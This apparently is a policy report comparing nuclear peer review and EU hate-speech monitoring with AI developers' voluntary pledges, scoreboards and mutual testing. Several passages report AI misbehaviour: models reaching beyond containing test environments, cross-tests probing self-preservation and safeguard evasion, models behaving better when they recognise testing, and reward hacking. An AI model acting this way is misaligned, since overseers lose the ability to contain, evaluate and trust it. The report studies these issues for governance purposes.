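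Peer review at INPO takes a lot of people. INPO has about 375 staff, including employees on loan from its members for up to two years, and a budget of about $110 million, according to its updated account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It expected to borrow another 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. The AI Safety Index, by comparison, relies on seven reviewers.

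The companies keep the reports and ratings confidential, but their chief executives have seen each other's. Rees describes a private session at their annual conference in which INPO's president showed the latest rating of every company by name. An executive with a badly run plant sat among peers who knew that an accident there could make them lose their own plants. The executive also had the power to improve the plant by replacing its managers or increasing its budget. INPO's own account is vaguer about the group session. According to that account, the ratings originated in a 1983 workshop for chief executives, and evaluators give each executive the rating privately at the end of a visit. The conference is still held, and Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) shows the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, on stage at the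 November 2025 conference.

If embarrassment fails, INPO can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. By 2007 it had never needed to suspend anyone. INPO notes that suspension would make it harder to get insurance, which an American reactor legally needs to operate. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, already reads INPO's evaluation reports for problems that could affect whether it will cover a plant. INPO is therefore only partly a scheme without sanctions, because its members know what sanctions it can use, even though it has rarely had to use them.

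The NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also backs INPO with its power to fine a company or close a plant. INPO normally leaves companies to report their own violations, but must make sure the NRC learns of any that a company doesn't report. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to share its own assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

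INPO's private criticism of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, had far more effect once the regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote to the owner, severely criticising its top managers, and the owner's chairman and president soon left.

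American reactors now run much better than they did in the early 1980s. By INPO's figures for 2007, they produced over 91% of their maximum output, up from 63%. Most had no automatic emergency shutdowns in a typical year, compared with six before, and workers' total radiation dose had fallen to about a seventh. Rees credits INPO with much of the early improvement. But every American operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Owners also had a strong financial reason to keep their plants running. INPO probably helped, since its teams examined the plants closely and returned often, but nobody can tell from these figures how much.

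INPO's visits did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. INPO blamed a weak safety culture at the plant and called the event a defining moment for the industry. Confidentiality makes such failures harder to assess, because the public cannot look up how INPO had rated a plant before something went wrong.

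Other industries have considered copying the model. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a presidential commission heard evidence from INPO's leaders. *Safety is not proprietary* (Oil Spill Commission), a chapter of the commission's report, argued that government oversight would not be enough unless the oil industry also reformed itself. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission saw a close parallel with nuclear power, since an oil company's reputation also depends on the industry's worst performers. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* expressed interest in the idea but pointed to obstacles. Oil companies compete with each other, so joint action by their executives raises antitrust concerns that regulated electricity companies mostly avoid. Oil companies also worry about exposing commercial secrets to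 a rival's engineers. These objections would apply at least as strongly to AI developers.

### Timing how platforms respond to hate speech

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission. They promised to review most valid notices about such posts within 24 hours and to remove the posts where necessary. The code had no fines. Outsiders did the checking, so it was not peer review, but it shows that repeated tests can influence companies without penalties.

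In each round of monitoring, organisations in several EU countries spent some weeks reporting posts they considered illegal under national law. They sent some notices as ordinary users and others through special channels for trusted reporters. Then they recorded how quickly each company responded and whether it removed the post. The Commission published the results, including a removal rate for each main platform.

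| Results published | Notices sent | Reviewed within 24 hours | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 2,575 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 2,982 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 4,392 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 4,364 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 3,634 | 64% | 64% |

The early rise is large, and unlike most scoreboard results it measures something the companies did. But the published figures were not the only pressure on them. After the first round, Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible, warned that they would have to act faster to convince her that Europe could manage without legislation. In 2017 Germany passed its own law, which gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and allowed fines of up to €50 million. Because the code and the law encouraged the same behaviour, the monitoring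 results cannot show how much the companies would have done for the code alone.

The gains did not last. The share of notices reviewed within a day fell from 90% in 2020 to 64% in 2022. More companies had joined by then, which could have changed the average, but older members' removal rates had also fallen. Between the 2020 and 2021 results, Facebook's rate dropped from 88% to 70% and YouTube's from 80% to 59%. YouTube's rate then rose to 90% in 2022, while Twitter removed only 45%. Swings as large as YouTube's suggest that the rates depend partly on which posts the organisations report.

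Free-expression groups raised a more basic objection from the beginning, that the tests measured how fast companies responded and how much they removed, but not whether they made the right decisions. No court ruled on the posts, so the removal rate shows only how often a company agreed with the organisation that complained. A company could have scored 100% by deleting every reported post, including lawful ones. The companies did seem to distinguish between types of content. In the 2020 results, they removed about 84% of posts calling for murder or violence and 58% of those using defamatory words or images against a group. A fairer test would also have included lawful posts that a company ought to leave up, and had independent lawyers judge a sample of the decisions.

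In January 2025, the EU brought a revised version of the code under its Digital Services Act, which lets the European Commission fine the largest platforms.

### Watching the work and having something to lose

The case that conduct changed is strongest for INPO and the hate speech code, and both involved direct observation. INPO's visitors watched crews at work, and the organisations in Europe checked whether posts were still online. Responsible Care relied on companies' reports about themselves and, later, on audits of their management systems. EU governments mostly discussed each other's plans and statistics.

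In both schemes, an outside authority also had powers that the group lacked. The NRC could close a reactor, and the EU could replace a voluntary code with a law. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, by Andrew King (Tuck School of Business), similarly concludes that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, evaluate members impartially and often use third parties to check compliance. However, the later results on certification suggest that even an impartial check may achieve nothing if it checks the wrong thing.

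The members' shared risks also matter. A nuclear company could protect itself from another company's accident only by helping to prevent it. Chemical companies were mainly protecting a shared reputation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect that reputation by improving the industry's image instead of its emissions. A small group is also easier to watch. INPO had 27 members in 2007, and for much of its history they hardly competed for customers.

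INPO had nearly all of these advantages, so its record can't show which were essential. Responsible Care's apparent success with accidents suggests that companies can learn a good deal from their peers without any penalty when the lessons save them money. Its failure on pollution suggests that peer disapproval isn't enough when a company would bear the cost of improving and others would get most of the benefit.

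## Joint pledges and mutual review among AI developers

Since 2023, AI developers have made several joint promises, mostly to governments. These promises give them the shared goals that soft coordination needs, but the later steps, where someone compares the developers' results and the developers question each other about them, are mostly missing.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect their model weights, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments,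 so outsiders had to work out what the companies had done.

The most thorough attempt came from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Two of the four researchers, Klyman and Bommasani, also worked on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the method is similar. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits which staff can reach the weights. The researchers then scored each of the 16 companies:

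Score = number of indicators with sufficient public evidence ÷ 30

The scoring used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% of them. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, and the researchers' agreement was noticeably weaker than that between the Transparency Index's scorers. Much of the disagreement arose because the pledges were vague. For instance, the companies had committed to "advancing privacy" without saying what would count as doing so.

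OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that a company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to guard. But some disclosure is evidently possible, so secrecy is only a partial excuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for weights, and each point went to at least one company.

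High scores can be misleading too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many got the points automatically because their models produce neither. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption prevents anyone from detecting abuse on its platforms. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the American government's AI Safety Institute, but the researchers could not tell whether its members shared anything about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let its testers use their models.

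The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum's published guidance on carrying out voluntary commitments may have contributed to the gap, but its members also include most of the largest American developers, which have more staff to write documents and more reason to expect scrutiny. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were those whose practices already fitted the pledges. Inflection, which did not belong to the Forum, fits that explanation poorly because it signed in the first group but scored only 37%.

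The bigger problem is that nobody had scored the companies before July 2023. OpenAI may already have been doing some of the 25 things it got credit for, so the scores cannot show how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior.

### The Seoul commitments and a missed deadline

The promise companies made in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check, because it included publishing a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In their 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published one. By then 20 companies had signed, four more than in Seoul, so eight signatories had not published a framework.

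The Future of Life Institute reported that seven of the nine companies in its AI Safety Index had signed by June 2026. Five of the seven had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other two, Z.ai and Mistral, still had not, 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed.

Missing the deadline seems to have brought Z.ai and Mistral only some criticism. The commitments were voluntary and had no penalties, and the index's reviewers did not visibly mark the two companies down for breaking them. For safety frameworks, they gave Z.ai a D-, the same as Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral an F, the same as DeepSeek, although Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had never made such a promise. This is reasonable if the grade is supposed to describe the quality of a company's framework, but it means that a company risks very little by signing a pledge it may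 not keep.

Companies that met the deadline still have to follow the frameworks they wrote. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented and the other three as in progress. It based Anthropic's entry on the company's own answer to the survey.

Some frameworks also refer to competitors in ways that could make peer pressure counterproductive. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk from their own models relative to what rivals' models already make possible. This has some logic, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. A developer with such a clause can use a rival's carelessness to justify relaxing its own precautions, whereas nuclear companies had to help their weakest member improve.

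### The Hiroshima reports

The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a code of conduct for AI developers that December. The code recommends 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on them. Since February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has invited companies to report on how they follow the code.

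The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The sections covered identifying risks, security, transparency, governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Companies answered in their own words and at any length, and the first reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

The Hiroshima process is, in form, the closest thing AI has to the European Union's open method of coordination. Both have common goals, common questions, regular reports, and a central body that publishes and analyses them. But EU officials also questioned each other's plans in person, and the Hiroshima process has no equivalent. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, companies in the first round suggested adding organised discussions in which they could learn from each other.

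Nobody routinely checks whether the answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires staff to confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for submitting false information, acting inconsistently with its report or going more than a year without filing. This sanction is mild, and a company that gave a false answer would face it only if someone else discovered that the answer was false.

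The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to the end of November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years. Google filed in the first round. The Future of Life Institute had found no report from Meta or xAI by June 2026. Many of the other organisations have little to do with frontier AI, such as the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea. A broad membership may spread good habits, but it puts little pressure on the few companies that build the most capable models.

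In September 2025, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of the early reports. It reported that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated" ways to evaluate risks, including attacks on their own models and the use of AI to test AI (OECD, 2025). Large technology companies had more advanced methods, especially for risks to society as a whole, and few other organisations had adopted technical tools such as watermarks. However, these were the first reports filed, so there was no earlier round to compare them with. The evidence of improvement came from the companies' own descriptions, which the OECD had not tested.

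Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI or AI policy, and interviewed some of those involved. Most answers were too general to verify. Companies often failed to distinguish current practices from plans, and they described their safety tests without giving results such as error rates. These problems arose partly because many questions asked only whether an organisation did something. The leading developers also tended to refer readers to their system cards and safety frameworks, so the reports added less to public knowledge than their length suggests.

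The reports are also hard to compare, and without comparison they are unlikely to create peer pressure. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Better questions could fix some of this, but companies may not want to be compared. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company may be reluctant to support comparisons that would expose its weaknesses.

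The companies told the OECD that writing a report helped them coordinate internally and clarify who was responsible for what. Studies of the open method of coordination found much the same effect on government ministries.

On 28 May 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a second version with different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use other companies' systems, which should make it easier to compare similar companies. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, but fewer than half had a new report on the list by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral were among those that did not. The OECD planned to analyse the reports it received by 1 September, but does not seem to have published the results yet.

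### Sharing warnings and testing a rival's models

Developers have tried two arrangements that come closer to peer review than pledges to governments do, since those pledges do not require companies to look at each other's work.

One is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new abilities. Sharing this information protects each member's own business, as sharing lessons from accidents does in the chemical industry, because an attacker who gets past one company's safeguards can try the same method on another's.

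Outsiders cannot see how much information the members of the Frontier Model Forum share. In the White House study, seven companies got a point for belonging to a forum that exchanges information about risks, largely because they were in the Frontier Model Forum, but the researchers had no record of the exchanges themselves. The Forum publishes no ratings of its members, and at the end of 2024 its six members did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese company. INPO includes every American reactor operator, whereas the AI developers with the lowest safety grades did not belong to the Forum.

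The other arrangement was an experiment in which two direct competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. They ran the tests in early summer 2025 and published the results in August. Each company gave the other access through its interface for software developers and relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the tests.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, for behaviors including flattering users, helping people do harm and trying to preserve themselves. It reported that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with dangerous projects. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models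 answered more of the questions but also got more wrong. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to get past their safeguards.

Both companies therefore published unflattering results about their own models as well as their rival's. Leniency was less of a danger than in most peer review, because competitors have a reason to find fault. A bigger problem was that each company chose the tests it ran and had probably used similar ones while developing its own models, which could have given those models an advantage. OpenAI warned that the comparisons were not exact.

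The exercise also lacked much of what makes nuclear peer review demanding. The models were already on the market, so a bad result could not delay their release. The testers saw how the models behaved but not how the other company trained them, handled warnings from staff or decided that a model was ready. Neither company had to fix the problems the other found, and no follow-up review was scheduled.

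| Arrangement | Common measurement | Who examines a member's work | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear peer review (INPO) | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Visiting teams that include staff from other plants | Required corrections, pressure from other executives, possible suspension |
| White House commitments (2023) | None | Nobody | Nothing formal |
| Seoul commitments | None | Nobody | Nothing formal |
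| Hiroshima reports | Shared questions, answered freely | Nobody; the OECD checks that reports are complete | Possible removal from a list, in cases of false or missing reports |
| Frontier Model Forum | No public ratings | Nobody, as far as outsiders can tell | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests | Each company's own tests | The other company | Publication |

Commercial secrecy explains some of the gaps, since an AI developer could lose its lead if a rival's researcher saw how it trains its models. Testing finished models avoids most of this problem, which is probably why two competitors could agree to it. Companies could also let rivals test unreleased models without showing how they were trained, though they would have to trust a rival with early knowledge of their next product.

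### The 2026 accord and a proposed limit on capability

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company should set up: internal controls to monitor the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and a board committee to oversee everyone involved. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond the test environments meant to contain them.

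The outside check goes further than the 2023 commitments. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies share no common auditor or testing method, so two of them could both report success after very different examinations. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings should include xAI, which was outside the Frontier Model Forum when Wang and colleagues scored the companies.

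On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, companies would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki thinks AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 and outpace improvements in monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he linked it to the promise to set standards under the accord.

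The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then over N tokens:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so an upper limit on capability would be a lower limit on perplexity or loss.

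The proposal resembles the paired thresholds that Campos and colleagues recommend, with perplexity as the indicator of danger and progress in monitoring as the indicator of control. It is attractive because a number is harder to reinterpret than a word such as "severe". But Pachocki did not name a first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. One candidate for the milestone is a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought.

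On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main limitation of Pachocki's measure is that it covers only pretraining, the first of two training stages, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and is rewarded for success. A company can therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without changing its score. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on an index that combines results from many tests of ability.

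| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to let the loss fall below 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit but o3 would not, even though o3 scored 12 points higher for ability. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost equal losses while their ability scores rose from 130 to 140.

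Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the measure. On most benchmarks, developers are tempted to make a model look better than it is, but here they would want it to look worse. A developer might, for example, exclude the kind of text used to measure the loss from pretraining and teach the same material in the second stage. Even honest figures may not be comparable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and that both affect the score.

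Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage. If the rewards are badly designed, a model can learn to earn high rewards without doing what its developer wanted. He reports that among recent Claude models, those with more pretraining had lower scores for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is only modest support, as he partly concedes, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

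The measure still has some use despite these objections. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, but only about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' private models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. That would be a substantial delay, but not the firm stop that "limit" suggests. A limit on computing power has problems too. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, many of them with far less.

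Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of a model's ability after all training is finished, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. Combining measures would be harder to game than a single number, but rivals would have more to negotiate and more room to disagree about whether a company had crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts.

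Developers rarely publish their pretraining losses, and Pachocki acknowledged that doing so gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and said he was responding in kind. OpenAI's example had persuaded Anthropic to release sensitive information without any threat of a penalty. Persuading Anthropic to stop training at an agreed point on that curve would be much harder, because it would lose far more if its rivals carried on.

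## What AI developers did after being scored

Since outside groups began scoring AI developers, some companies have published more about their work and some have taken back safety promises, but either change could have happened without the scores.

### How to tell whether a scoreboard caused a change

The most convincing evidence that a score led a developer to change would be a change soon after the score came out, in something the publisher measured the same way before and after. Similar unscored companies would need to have stayed the same. There should also be no other obvious cause, such as a new law, a newspaper investigation, customer pressure or a new chief executive.

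Research on face recognition comes close to this standard. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers tested three companies' systems in 2017 and found that they worked much better for some groups of people than for others. A year later, a follow-up study tested the same three companies and two more. The original three had narrowed their gaps considerably, but the two added companies had gaps about as large as the original three had in 2017. General progress in the technology should have helped all five, so public criticism probably explains why the original three improved.

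Publishers of AI safety scoreboards can seldom compare scored developers with unscored ones, because they try to score every important developer. They also keep revising their indicators as the technology changes.

### New disclosures in 2024

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, gave ten developers an average of 37 points out of 100. Early the next year, the second index scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, and the average rose to 58.

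In 2023 the team searched for public information itself, but in 2024 it asked each company to report on every indicator, and then published the reports. On average, the companies released new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points, or about two-thirds of the rise in scores. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed that training its model had used 812 megawatt-hours of energy. AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model the team was scoring, and the company's score rose from 25 to 75.

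Some of the new information was less substantial. The largest share of all the new information concerned workers paid to create or label training data, and in much of it, companies said they used no such workers. OpenAI's only new disclosure was a clarification about detecting AI-generated content, and its score rose by one point.

This is still the strongest evidence that a scoreboard changed what AI developers disclose. The indicators had not changed, and much of the information first appeared in reports that the team had requested, so it is hard to attribute its publication to a law or a news story. A few companies told the team they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were, which may explain why some companies cooperated.

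The 2024 scores do not seem to have depended on a low score in 2023. The six developers that the team scored for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the eight it had scored before. The newcomers were not a true comparison group, because they had volunteered, could read the indicators in advance and filled in the same report. But their results suggest that a detailed request for information affected scores more than an earlier bad ranking did.

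### A lower average in 2025

In 2025 the average fell to 41, close to where it had started. The headline figure makes the retreat look larger than it was.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Filed its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Yes |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Yes |
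| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Yes |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | No |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Yes |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 | |

The team scored a different set of companies. Two of the three top scorers from 2024 were no longer included, and the newcomers included xAI and the image generator Midjourney, which got 14 points each. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from 55 to 49. For the seven that filed their own reports both times, it fell only from 56 to 54.

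Wan and colleagues also changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 they used, nine were unchanged, 55 were new, and 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Because they also made some points harder to earn, a company could have disclosed as much as before and scored lower.

Still, the average for the seven companies changed little because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. IBM and Writer together gained 47 points, while the other five together lost 60. Some of those losses occurred because companies stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had trained its model on, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. It also released no technical report for Llama 4, although its report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of behaviour it tried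 to prevent.

These are real retreats, because the companies gave worse answers to the same question. Wan and colleagues link them to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. Google similarly said it withheld how much computing power it used because the figures could help competitors work out its methods. These companies knew that the team would score them, so scoring was not enough to stop them from disclosing less. Scoring may have slowed the retreat, but there are no unscored companies to compare them with.

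### Who kept answering

In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that the team contacted filed a report. In 2025 the team contacted 23, and only seven filed, all of which had filed the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business with corporate customers, and a third said its staff were too busy. Anthropic did not file either, but it discussed its draft score with the team at length.

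Participation matters because much of the index's effect comes from the exchange with companies. Companies gained an average of 9.7 points by discussing their draft scores, without which the overall average in 2025 would have been about 31. Companies that filed their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25, partly because open companies are more willing to file. Even on six indicators that any outsider could check, such as whether a company had released its model's weights, the companies that filed did better, by 4.6 points to 3.5. But on 59% of the indicators for data, computing power and other resources, only companies that filed scored any points.

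Companies' disclosure about how they protect model weights improved. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found nothing public on this from 11 of 16 companies. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different companies and applied different standards, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

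IBM's 95 points are the highest score in the index's history. The index clearly shaped what IBM published, since almost every IBM answer follows the format of the sample answers that the index's team gave companies for each indicator. IBM also had a commercial reason to take part, because it advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy. The three top scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Having such customers does not guarantee openness, since Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

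### Why the largest developers score in the middle

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index scored between 31 and 46. To explain these scores, Wan and colleagues argued that large developers avoid the bottom of the index but gain little from reaching the top. For instance, publishing details of training data could help a developer's opponents in a copyright lawsuit.

The changes since 2023 fit the second half of this explanation. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest by 2025. They would presumably have tried harder to stay at the top if it had mattered much to them.

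The first half has less support. DeepSeek, which is not a member, scored 32, one point more than Meta, so a company can score in the middle without being a member. The members also don't all disclose the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta matched each of the other members on fewer than 70. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Nobody has tested the explanation by, for example, asking the companies' staff how they decided what to disclose.

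### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers more than disclosure, so its grades could in principle capture changes in what companies do.

| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
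| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Grades mostly rose through 2025 and then stalled. In the latest edition, one company's grade rose and four companies' grades fell. The indicators have changed much less than the Transparency Index's, at least recently, but the Future of Life Institute added two, serious incidents and military use, on which several companies had bad news to report. The institute also added a reviewer. Small changes in grade, such as OpenAI's drop from C+ to C, are therefore weak evidence that the company itself changed.

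Meta's improvement followed a change in leadership, and the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers noticed a new attitude to the risks of advanced AI. The new leaders may have cared more about safety, the company's reputation, or both. xAI's decline also has explanations unrelated to the index. Reviewers criticised the company over reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children and that people had used Grok to digitally undress others in photographs, including minors.

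Mistral differs from the other companies in too many ways to serve as the missing comparison group. The institute had never graded it before, and it came last, as one would expect if grading improved companies. But the Transparency Index has also scored Mistral, and its score there fell 37 points in a year.

Five companies answered the institute's survey in each of the last two editions, but between them Meta started answering and xAI stopped. A steady total can therefore hide that a company has become harder to assess.

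Companies have said little in public about the index. After the Summer 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* the assessment did not take all of its safety work into account. xAI responded to Reuters' request for comment on the next edition with what seemed to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies." Neither said it would change anything because of its grade.

### Requests that companies met and ignored

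The institute specifically asked developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, but OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, before the first edition of the index. A few months earlier, journalists had revealed that the company pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, so the press is a much more likely cause than the index.

In July 2025 OpenAI was still the only company in the index with a published whistleblowing policy, and the institute recommended that Anthropic publish one too. Anthropic had done so by June 2026. The timing and the specific recommendation suggest that the index may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, but nothing public shows that it was decisive. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI workers who want to report risks, was also campaigning for companies to publish these policies, and California had passed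 a law that protects such workers. Google DeepMind and Meta faced the same pressures and still have not published a full policy, though they have disclosed some details, partly in their survey answers.

Companies have been slower to meet more demanding requests. The institute complained in earlier editions that developers rarely give numerical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and reviewers repeated this complaint in 2026. The reviewers also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

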